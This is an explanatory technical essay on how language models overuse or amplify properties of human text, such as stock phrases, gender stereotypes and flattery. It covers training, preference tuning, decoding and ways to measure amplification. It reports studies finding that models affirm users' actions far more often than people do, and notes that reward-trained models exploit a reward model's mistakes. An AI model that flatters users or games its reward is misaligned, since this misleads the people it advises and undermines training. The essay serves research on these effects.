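# How language models amplify properties of human text beyond the human rate

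## How language models are trained and how they produce text

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a vast collection of human writing. It then writes by predicting one piece of text after another. Measurements show that some properties occur far more often in model output than in comparable human writing, and others far less often. Researchers have documented such gaps for toxic language, social stereotypes, flattery and style. The causes they propose lie in the training text, the training method or the rule that picks each word.

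*AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, compared articles that people published before ChatGPT with articles that models wrote on the same 9,974 topics. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 used the phrase "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers. It also used far fewer em dashes, although the em dash is the best-known supposed mark of machine prose.

The other measurement concerns advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked eleven models everyday personal questions and found that the models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than human respondents, who did so 39% of the time. The models also affirmed 51% of posters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The human rate for those posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose authors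 the forum had judged to be at fault, so the advice questions are the fairer comparison.

People write "this matters" and take the side of friends who ask for advice, so we would expect a model trained on their writing to do both at some rate. Understanding why that rate might rise above the human rate requires knowing what training adjusts and how the trained model produces text.

### Tokens and likelihood training

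Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of a 12-word German sentence that comes to 27 tokens.

Given some text, which researchers call the context, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the context of everything before it:

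P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

where the upright bar means "given". If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" then follows with probability 0.77, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.34.

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the token that came next and computes its negative logarithm, which is the loss. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the next word was "all" and 2.53 if it was "that", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.08. The program then changes the parameters slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection. The average loss is called the cross-entropy. Minimising it is the same as giving the training text the highest possible probability, so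 the method is called likelihood training. The loss has no term for whether the text is true or polite. Where people continue the same words in different ways, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of those continuations. The argument that a perfect imitator would match human rates starts from this fact.

During training, the model predicts each word from the human text before it, even where it would have written something different. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. When the model generates text, it predicts from its own earlier words, and the training loss does not measure how well it does that.

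Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. According to Jurafsky and Martin, open models learn mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's snapshots of the web, together with more carefully selected material such as Wikipedia and books. Before training, developers remove duplicates and adult content, and use automatic classifiers to remove toxic passages. The classifiers often flag harmless text too, for instance in minority dialects such as African American English. Authors from the United States and other developed countries also wrote a disproportionate share of what remains. The human text that a model imitates is therefore a selection from what people write, so even before training, some properties may be more or less common in it than in the writing of people at large.

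A model trained only in this way is a base model. It continues text, and it answers questions only because answers often follow questions in its training data, as in the many question-and-answer lists on the web. If a context contains the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and ends with "A:", a good base model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin".

### Post-training

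Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known version, which starts from OpenAI's GPT-3 and has two main steps.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write example answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token loss as before. The model is still learning by imitation, but it now imitates a small group of hired writers answering requests instead of the web at large.

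Preference training then changes the goal. Annotators no longer write answers themselves. They compare answers that the model produced and mark which is better, which is less work, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual form, the reward model's scores r for two answers A and B translate into a probability that a judge prefers A:

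P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means the judge would choose A about 73% of the time. The assistant model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward at every token for differences between the assistant's probabilities and those of the fine-tuned model, because a model trained to maximize the reward without this penalty ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

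The scores record which of two answers a judge would pick. They don't measure how often a person would have written either one, so training on human preferences is one of the first causes to suspect in any case of amplification. The goals of predicting human text and producing answers people prefer can diverge early in training. Ouyang and colleagues found that after a single pass through the example answers, their fine-tuned models began to get worse at predicting answers they had not trained on. Further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

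*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists among the limits of this early work that the labelers who judged answers were not representative and that the data were almost entirely in English. Developers may now also use another language model to judge answers. Some skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the assistant directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

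Recent models go through more stages than these two. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes three stages of base training followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning now often uses tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics problems, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning and then more reinforcement learning. For the second round of fine-tuning, the developers selected the best outputs of the model they had just trained, so R1 was then learning partly from text that a model wrote.

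Some direct evidence suggests that post-training widens the gap between model and human writing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes a study in which Reinhart and colleagues gave models extracts from genres such as television scripts and academic articles. The models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. Instruction-trained models differed most from humans in grammar, vocabulary and style. This finding alone doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the example answers and how much from the judges.

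### Drawing text from the probabilities

A trained model supplies probabilities for the next token, and a separate decoding rule turns them into text. The simplest rule, plain sampling, draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it, adds the token to the context, and repeats.

The other common rules for choosing a token alter the probabilities. Temperature sampling divides every score by a number, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable tokens more probable, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, so the same context always yields the same text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable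 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

The table applies these rules to the four-word example. The figures for plain sampling and the two temperatures come from Jurafsky and Martin, and the last two columns follow from the definitions.

| Next token | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Greedy choice | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
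|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

Beam search compares whole sequences, so it does not fit in such a table. At each step it keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts, as *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes, and at the end it returns the most probable complete one. The result can differ from greedy choice. Suppose a token with probability 0.44 is followed by one with 0.5, and a token with 0.33 is followed by one with 0.9. Greedy choice would start with the 0.44 token, but the second pair is more probable (0.30 versus 0.22).

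Only plain sampling preserves the model's own rates. In the example, nucleus sampling never picks the word "that", and a temperature of 0.5 lowers its rate from about one draw in twelve to one in fifty, although the model has not changed. Developers accept this distortion because plain sampling occasionally picks an odd token, after which the text can drift off topic. Each such token is improbable, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of them, and their probabilities add up. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, a small model by present standards, and Jurafsky and Martin still give it as the reason for altering the probabilities.

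### Conditional and overall rates

The figures in the table apply only to the context "So long and thanks for", and a different context would produce a different table. A language model computes conditional rates, meaning how often something follows a particular context. No single setting inside the model fixes how often it writes "all", flatters or insults. Measuring an overall rate requires counting occurrences in a batch of outputs, and the result depends as much on the prompts as on the model.

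Suppose that a stock phrase occurs in 10% of marketing pages and 0.1% of scientific articles, and that a training collection is 5% marketing and 95% science. The phrase then occurs in about 0.6% of all documents. If a model learned the rate for each genre exactly and users asked it only for marketing copy, it would produce the phrase in 10% of its answers. That is nearly 17 times the overall rate in its training data, even though it matches the human rate for marketing pages. An overall rate can also hide a real distortion, if a model overuses a phrase in one genre and underuses it in another. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a preprint that found early signs of this pattern for the figure of speech in which a writer makes a statement and immediately corrects it to a grander one.

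Social associations work in the same way. After the words "The professor said that", the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" reflect how writers have continued sentences about professors, regardless of how common each pronoun is across the whole collection. A fair comparison between models and people therefore has to use the same context for both. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, do this strictly for single tokens: they fix the prompt and all the text generated so far, then compare the model's probabilities with those of the population it is meant to represent. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same questions. Graphite matched articles by topic, which is looser because articles on the same topic can differ in readership and purpose. Part of that factor of 116 may reflect a difference in the kind of article,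 though the difference would have to be very large to account for all of it.

The context of a deployed assistant also includes text that the user did not write. Developers place a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included an instruction to use a "natural, warm, and empathetic" tone in emotional conversations. A stranger answering the same question on a forum has no such instructions. If the assistant's reply is warmer, some of the difference may come from the system prompt, and a study that compares only the user's question and the two replies will attribute it to the model.

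## What counts as amplification and how it is measured

Amplification means that a property occurs more often, or more strongly, in model output than in a reference under the same conditions. The reference can be human text, human answers or real-world statistics, and the base rate is how often the property occurs there. The conditions include the prompt and the decoding settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) changed only the sampling settings of trained image generators and found that some settings strengthened a bias from the training data while others weakened it.

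Suppose that women make up 25% of the engineers in a body of human text. If women are also 25% of the engineers in a model's output, the model reproduces the human rate. If they are 10%, the model amplifies the male majority, and if they are 40%, it reduces that majority. If they are 60%, most of the engineers are women, so the model has reversed the majority. Reversal requires a neutral point, which here is an even split. A stock phrase has no neutral point, so a model can only overuse it, underuse it or match the human rate.

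Mode collapse is a loss of variety among a model's outputs. If half of all human stories have a heroine, and a model writes only two stories, one about a woman and one about a man, equally often, it matches the human rate for heroines but its stories are far less varied than people's. Collapse and amplification can also occur together. If 60% of people give the same answer to a question and a model always gives it, the model has both lost variety and amplified that answer.

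Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, measured this kind of sameness in sentence structure. They labelled each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences of labels that recurred across a set of texts, such as the sequence for "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive". In summaries of film reviews, about 95% of model outputs contained a recurring six-word pattern, compared with 46% of human-written summaries. Longer texts are more likely to contain one, so the researchers also counted patterns per word. By that measure, all nine models were more repetitive than people in film and news summaries, but in medical reviews, where human writing is also formulaic, only two were.

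The researchers drew the patterns for each set of texts from that same set, so these figures measure repetition within it. Shaib and colleagues also found that 75% of the patterns of one model, OLMo, were among the most common sequences in a sample of its training data, compared with 34% of other sequences. Showing that OLMo amplifies these patterns would also require comparing how often each one occurs in its output and in its training data.

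Model collapse develops over repeated training on model output. Rare content disappears first, and quality declines later. Detecting collapse takes several generations of models, whereas detecting amplification takes only one model and a reference.

### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

If a property has base rate p and the model's rate is q, there are three common ways to express the gap:

ratio = q / p

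difference = q − p

odds ratio = [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

The odds are the probability that the property occurs divided by the probability that it does not. The choice of measure can change which case looks worst.

| Base rate | Model's rate | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 4 | 6 points | 4.3 |
| 40% | 88% | 2.2 | 48 points | 11 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 2.25 |

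The first row has the largest ratio and the smallest difference, and its odds ratio falls between those of the other two rows. The ratio is the natural choice for rare properties such as a stock phrase, but the base rate limits how large it can be. From a base rate of 40%, it cannot exceed 2.5. The ratio also depends on whether one counts the property or its absence. In the second row, the property becomes 2.2 times as common while its absence becomes a fifth as common. The odds ratio is 11 for the property and 1/11 for its absence, so it describes the same change either way. The difference gives the number of outputs in a hundred that are affected. It is the only one of the three measures that can be calculated when the base rate is zero, as it was for the Reddit posts in the study by Cheng and colleagues.

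Odds ratios are harder to picture because the same ratio can mean a large or small change in share, depending on the starting share. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examines stories that successive versions of OLMo 3 wrote about workers whose gender the prompt left open. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a share of 20% to 44%, but a share of 90% only to 97%. These ratios measure the effect of post-training and do not by themselves show a gap from human text.

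### Origin of the term

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "bias amplification" in a study of a model that labels the activity in a photograph and the people and things involved. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the images the trained model labelled as cooking. The abstract gives this result as a gap between women and men, which grew from about 33 points to 68. By the measures above, the share of women rose by 17 points, with a ratio of 1.25 and an odds ratio of about 2.6, while the share of men halved.

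For each activity, Zhao and colleagues calculated a bias score, the share of images in which the person was of a given gender. They measured amplification by taking the gender shown in more than half of the training images and subtracting its score in those images from its score in the model's labels. The average increase was 5.0 points across 212 activities and 3.6 points across 66 kinds of object in a second dataset, COCO. Only 46% of the activities showed any amplification. For activities in which at least 70% of the training images showed one gender, that gender's score rose by an average of 7.2 points.

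This calculation assumes that the true share of male cooks is the same in the new images as in the training images. It also assumes that each image has a correct label, because the cook in the photograph is either a man or a woman. All the amplification in such a task consists of labelling errors, so a perfectly accurate model would have none. Hall and colleagues later used artificial biases to study when classifiers make such errors.

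*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found several faults in the original measure. It ignores how common each group is overall. Men appear in 56% of the COCO images with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But the dataset has about two and a half times as many men as women, so men appear with ovens less often than chance would predict. When the trained model linked ovens to women more strongly than the dataset did, the measure recorded a 10-point reduction in bias. The measure also counts only positive associations, which can hide changes when there are more than two groups.

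The measure also mixes two kinds of error. Among the images that the model labelled with a keyboard, the share of men rose from 70% to 83%. The presence of a man could lead the model to predict a keyboard that isn't there, or the presence of a keyboard could lead it to label the person as a man. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two errors and found that the model overpredicted men in pictures of keyboards but missed keyboards in pictures of men.

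Their replacement computes a score for each direction:

BiasAmp = average over all pairs of [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

Each pair consists of a group, such as women, and a task, such as recognising an oven. Δ is the model's rate minus the true rate, either of the task given the group or of the group given the task. The value of y is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, given how common each is, and 0 otherwise. Strengthening either a positive or a negative association therefore counts as amplification. In language, predicting the task from the group corresponds to choosing an occupation after "she", and predicting the group from the task corresponds to choosing a pronoun after "the nurse".

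*Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (2023) explains that a score of zero means no amplification and a negative score means that the model weakens the bias. A negative score can also mean that the model reverses the bias. If two groups are equally common, a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 60% to 40% both contribute −20 points, though only the second changes which group is in the majority. *DPA* (2024) reviews later measures and points out that none of them could detect both increases and decreases in each direction when the dataset is balanced.

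Wang and Russakovsky also reanalysed the COCO result. The model had predicted a man in 75.6% of images, although men were present in 71.2%. When they adjusted the threshold for choosing "man" so that the overall share of men was correct, average amplification on the test images fell from 4.0 points to 0.1. Almost all the amplification had come from predicting men too often overall, rather than from stronger links between men and particular objects. When a language model shifts one gender's share across many occupations at once, the change could likewise come from a general shift towards one gender rather than from stronger links between gender and particular occupations.

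Retraining a model can also change its bias considerably, even when its accuracy stays the same, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting confidence intervals. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 gave no error bars.

A model can be unfair without amplifying bias. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that amplification does not depend on any standard of equal treatment, because it compares a model only with its data. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS showed almost no amplification, yet it wrongly classified people as high-risk at very different rates in two racial groups.

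### Four references for text

A sentence such as "The [blank] went on a walk" has no correct completion, so researchers who study text have to choose a baseline to compare a model's completions with. Wang and Russakovsky showed how much the result depends on this choice. They measured which pronouns a version of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, predicted for different occupations, then compared the same outputs with three baselines. The amplification score was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 (only just distinguishable from zero) against Wikipedia, which is part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 against United States labour statistics.

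The most direct baseline for measuring amplification of training data is the training corpus itself. Shaib and colleagues point out that most developers do not release theirs, and Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) say in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that this has held back research on where bias comes from. Even an open corpus is difficult to use. Dolma, the OLMo corpus, contains about three trillion tokens, so Thaler and colleagues worked from a sample of 100,000 documents for each occupation. Researchers must also decide which passages in the corpus are comparable to a given prompt.

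Human continuations of the same prompt are the closest substitute. Researchers cut off a human text, have the model continue it, and compare its continuation with what the author wrote, so both have the same context. Each text usually has only one human continuation, though, so researchers can estimate a rate only across many prompts. If the texts come from a different mixture of sources than the training data, a gap between the model's rate and the human rate may reflect that difference. If they come from the training data itself, the model may have partly memorized them.

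A third option is to ask people the same question and compare their answers with the model's. This suits advice and opinions, although many studies of flattery have no human answers. The comparison shows how an assistant differs from the respondents, but they did not write the training corpus, and people may answer a researcher differently from how they write online. A model that flatters more than the respondents do may have learned from writers who flatter more.

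Real-world statistics, such as the share of nurses who are women, show whether a model gives an accurate picture of society. Comparisons with them, including the census comparisons of generated stories, cannot separate a distortion the model introduced from one it copied. Roos and colleagues make this objection to claims of amplification in image generators, and add that the source of the distortion affects whether developers should fix the data or the model. Text can depart from reality because writers mention what is unusual and leave out what everyone knows, a tendency called reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) separated this bias from the models' own distortion by comparing models with both written text and people's judgements of the colours of objects. On average, the models exaggerated the skew of the text by 5.23% for objects with one typical colour and 6.26% for objects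 with several. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found evidence that much larger models overcome some of this bias.

The last three references can still provide evidence about training data if the gap is as large as the 116-fold one Graphite reports for "this matters", but a gap of five points could easily come from a poorly chosen comparison.

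### When prompts differ from the training text

Access to the corpus does not guarantee a fair comparison. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training images and captions are public. For each of 62 occupations they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, and used an automatic classifier to estimate the share of women in both sets. They defined amplification as

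A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so amplification was 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

However, the captions differed from the prompts, which never mentioned gender. About 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics had a gender word, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Among the engineer captions that did not mention gender, 10% of the images showed women, the same as the model's rate. An occupation could also mean different things in the captions and in the model's images. "President" in the captions often referred to the head of a company or association, while the model tended to draw national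 leaders.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation with training images whose captions were closer to the prompts, and then with the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 points |
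| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |
| Captions used as prompts, without gender words | 2.05 points |

The 0.68 figure understates the model's amplification because it includes captions with gender words. The model followed those words in 98.4% of cases, which pulls the average towards zero. The 2.05 points for captions without such words are a better estimate of what the model adds when the caption doesn't specify a gender. Both figures were statistically distinguishable from zero, so matching removed most of the amplification but not all of it. The formula would also give a change from 30% women to 70% a score of zero. The researchers excluded occupations whose majority reversed, so their averages describe only the remaining ones.

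Text models have the same problem. Writers may specify "a female mechanic" but write only "a mechanic" when the mechanic is a man. A count of every sentence about mechanics includes those that specify gender this way, but a test prompt such as "The mechanic said that" resembles only those that don't. For a matched comparison, researchers can select corpus passages that resemble their prompts, or cut corpus passages short and have the model continue them. They also need more than one prompt, because wording alone can change the result. Stable Diffusion, for example, produced mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work". Whatever its cause, the skew is real for a user who types a short prompt and gets almost no female engineers, but a matched comparison helps determine whether the model created it.

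### Text models and their own corpora

Thaler and colleagues are among the few to have compared a language model with its training corpus. In Dolma, they counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned any of 220 occupations, and female words outnumbered male words for only 28. They then had OLMo 7B continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". In most sectors, the base model's share of women was even lower than the corpus's, by 5.7 points in computing and mathematics and 15.7 in farming, fishing and forestry. The post-trained versions mostly had a higher share of women than the corpus. In architecture and engineering, the version that had also received preference training exceeded the corpus by 51 points.

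The researchers counted gendered words sentence by sentence in the corpus, but for the model they classified whole responses as male or female and discarded any that contained words of both genders. Discarding mixed responses exaggerates majorities. Suppose each response contains two gendered words, and each word independently has a 40% chance of being female. Then 16% of responses are entirely female and 36% entirely male, so only 31% of the responses that are kept are female. Gendered words in a real response often refer to the same person, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it is in the same direction as the base model's result. The prompts were also not matched to corpus sentences. The much larger shift after post-training is harder to attribute to the counting method, although the post-trained models also received questions instead of unfinished sentences.

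*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) also compares a model with its corpus. ClinicalBERT is BERT with further training on hospital notes. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and measured how they changed the probability of words such as "refused" or "agreed" compared with "White male". Soetan then checked whether each difference had the same sign as the difference between racial groups in the notes. For example, "refused" occurred 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes of Black patients and 7.75 times in those of White patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan reports that 21 of 32 significant differences contradicted the notes, and concludes that the model's bias comes mainly from amplification rather than its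 training data.

A difference with the opposite sign, however, is a reversal. Only the 11 differences that agreed with the notes could have been amplified, and a test of signs cannot show whether those became larger or smaller. A reversal also doesn't show that the bias originated in the model, because BERT had been trained on general text before the hospital notes and could have learned the association there.

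The corpus figures are also a weak basis for comparison. They count a word across all notes for a racial group, regardless of context or gender, whereas the model's probabilities are for particular sentences. Soetan also took each patient's race from other tables in the hospital database, not from the notes themselves. Many notes may therefore never mention race, and the model could not have linked race to the words in those notes. The samples also appear to be tiny. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 tokens, which suggests that their notes contain only about 2,400 tokens and that a single occurrence gives a rate of 4.17. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.17 for Hispanic patients and 4.38 for White patients, so one more occurrence in the Hispanic patients' notes would have made their rate the higher of the two.

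The audit's tables list only 17 significant differences, not 32. Of the 16 that have a corresponding rate in the notes, 13 have the opposite sign, so the tables support the general pattern but not the reported percentage. The audit does show that the inserted descriptions change the model's word choices. Determining whether those changes depart from the notes would require the corpus rates for comparable sentences, and Soetan lists calculating them as future work.

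## Why a perfect imitator would match human rates

A comparison with the training corpus can show that a model overuses a word or strengthens an association, but it doesn't identify the cause. A short argument helps to narrow the causes down. A language model would reproduce the rate of every property of human text if six premises held:

1. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal those of the data.
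2. Training comes close to that minimum.
3. Plain sampling draws the text.
4. No later training changes the probabilities.
5. The prompts in use resemble contexts in the training text.
6. The human reference comes from the same distribution as the training text.

Here "the data" means the wider body of writing from which the collection was sampled, because almost every long context occurs only once in the collection itself. The probability of a complete text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gives each next token the probability it has in that writing also gives every complete text the right probability. Insults, flattery and stock phrases then occur as often in the model's output as in human text, and the same is true of any other property one might count. If a model does amplify a property, at least one premise of this argument must be false.

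### Why the lowest loss requires equal probabilities

Suppose that 30% of writers continue a context with one word and 70% with another. A model that assigns 30% and 70% has an average loss of 0.611 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones. A model that assigns 40% and 60% has a loss of 0.632. The difference, about 0.02 nats, is the KL divergence, the extra loss from using the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. For true probabilities p and model probabilities q, summed over all tokens,

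average loss = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p / q)

The first term is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because writers continue the same context differently. The second is the KL divergence. It cannot be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. If every token has some chance of occurring,

KL = −Σ p ln(q / p) ≥ −Σ p (q / p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 0

and the two sides are equal only if q = p for every token. This proves the first premise.

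Whenever a model's rate for some kind of text differs from the data's, adjusting the model can therefore lower the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows this by multiplying the model's probability for every text in some set by a factor s, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is the model's rate for that set minus the data's rate. If the model produces such texts too often, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss. The paper applies the adjustment to the model's most probable texts, but the calculation is the same for insults or flattery.

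A real network may not be able to make this adjustment, because it writes one token at a time and would have to lower the probability of an insult several words before it appears. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind current language models, can do so if they are large enough. The theorem concerns detectors, which are small networks that read a passage of k tokens and output yes or no. One example is a toxicity classifier, and the measured amplification is the gap between its rates of "yes" on model text and on human text. Any detector with such a gap can be used to build a correction that a slightly larger network could contain. Therefore, if a network of a suitably chosen size has the lowest loss possible for that size, no such detector has a gap larger than a chosen limit.

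The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest loss, which practical training doesn't guarantee. Rare properties also need a more precise guarantee, and the bound on the network's size grows with the fourth power of the precision. Tightening the guarantee from within ten percentage points to within one makes the bound 10,000 times as large.

Some evidence suggests that real base models make the easier corrections. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question by plain sampling and checked whether the share of the most common answer matched how often that answer was correct. The two matched for nearly all base models, even small ones, when the models answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. The researchers had predicted this, because a network can correct the rate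 of an answer only if it can estimate, before the first word, how likely it is to arrive at that answer. By the same reasoning, training should correct a property more easily when it is predictable from the prompt than when it emerges late in a text.

A model can pass such a test without matching the data in every context. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always assigns each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Its probabilities are correct on average, and it would use every word at the human rate, but it would write nonsense.

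### How much room a small error leaves

Training ends somewhere above the minimum, so the useful question is what a small remaining error permits. Sort all possible texts into those that have a property and those that don't. Grouping texts in this way can never increase the KL divergence. If the property has rate p in the data and q in the model's output, then

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)) ≤ KL

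where KL is the divergence for the whole text. With a base rate of 1% and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the model's rate can lie anywhere from about 0.05% to about 4.4%. The table gives the permitted range for other cases.

| Base rate | KL = 0.002 nats | KL = 0.02 nats | KL = 0.2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.05% to 4.4% | almost 0 to 22% |
| 10% | 8.2% to 12% | 5.1% to 17% | 0.6% to 38% |
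| 50% | 47% to 53% | 40% to 60% | 21% to 79% |

If a model's average loss is 0.02 nats per text above the minimum, it can make a property found in half of all texts at most a fifth more common, but it can make a property found in one text in a hundred more than four times as common. It can amplify rare properties more because they contribute little to the average loss. A model that doubles a rate of 1% could save only 0.003 nats per text by correcting it. If a phrase occurs in 1 in 10,000 human articles and 116 in 10,000 of a model's, the same ratio Graphite found for "this matters", the difference could add as little as 0.011 nats per article to the loss. A low loss is therefore not evidence that a model uses a rare phrase at the human rate.

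A simpler bound, Pinsker's inequality, limits the gap to the square root of half the divergence, whatever the base rate. A divergence of 0.02 nats gives a limit of 10 percentage points, which is nearly exact for a property found in half of all texts but far too loose for one found in 1%. Skobelev and colleagues use the same inequality to limit how far a model's repetitiveness can differ from people's.

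All these limits describe the worst case. A model could reach 4.4% only if it had no other fault, but real errors are spread over facts, grammar, topics and much else. The bound is the most amplification possible at a given loss, and the actual amount has to be measured.

Kalai and colleagues describe one case in which imperfect learning must raise a rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from texts that mention them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement it trained on was true. Their reasoning builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample has missed. When a birthday is missing, a base model whose probabilities are right on average has to spread them over many dates,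 nearly all of which are wrong. With error-free training text, the rate of false statements about birthdays therefore rises from zero to at least 20%, even without any effect from decoding or post-training.

### Why the guarantee weakens over long texts

The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over human contexts. An error of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats after ten tokens and 2 nats after a hundred. At 2 nats, the bound would allow a property with a base rate of 1% to appear in 87% of outputs, so it barely limits the rate.

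Current models are in this range. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of public base models on web text from August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the models' training text. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, had a loss of 0.334 nats per byte (a byte is about one letter of English). They estimate that a perfect model's loss would be 0.317. The difference of about 0.016 nats per byte comes to 1.6 nats for a sentence of 100 letters, enough to permit a property's rate to rise from 1% to 82%. A perfect model's loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.260 to 0.334, so the true gap could be close to zero or more than four times the estimate.

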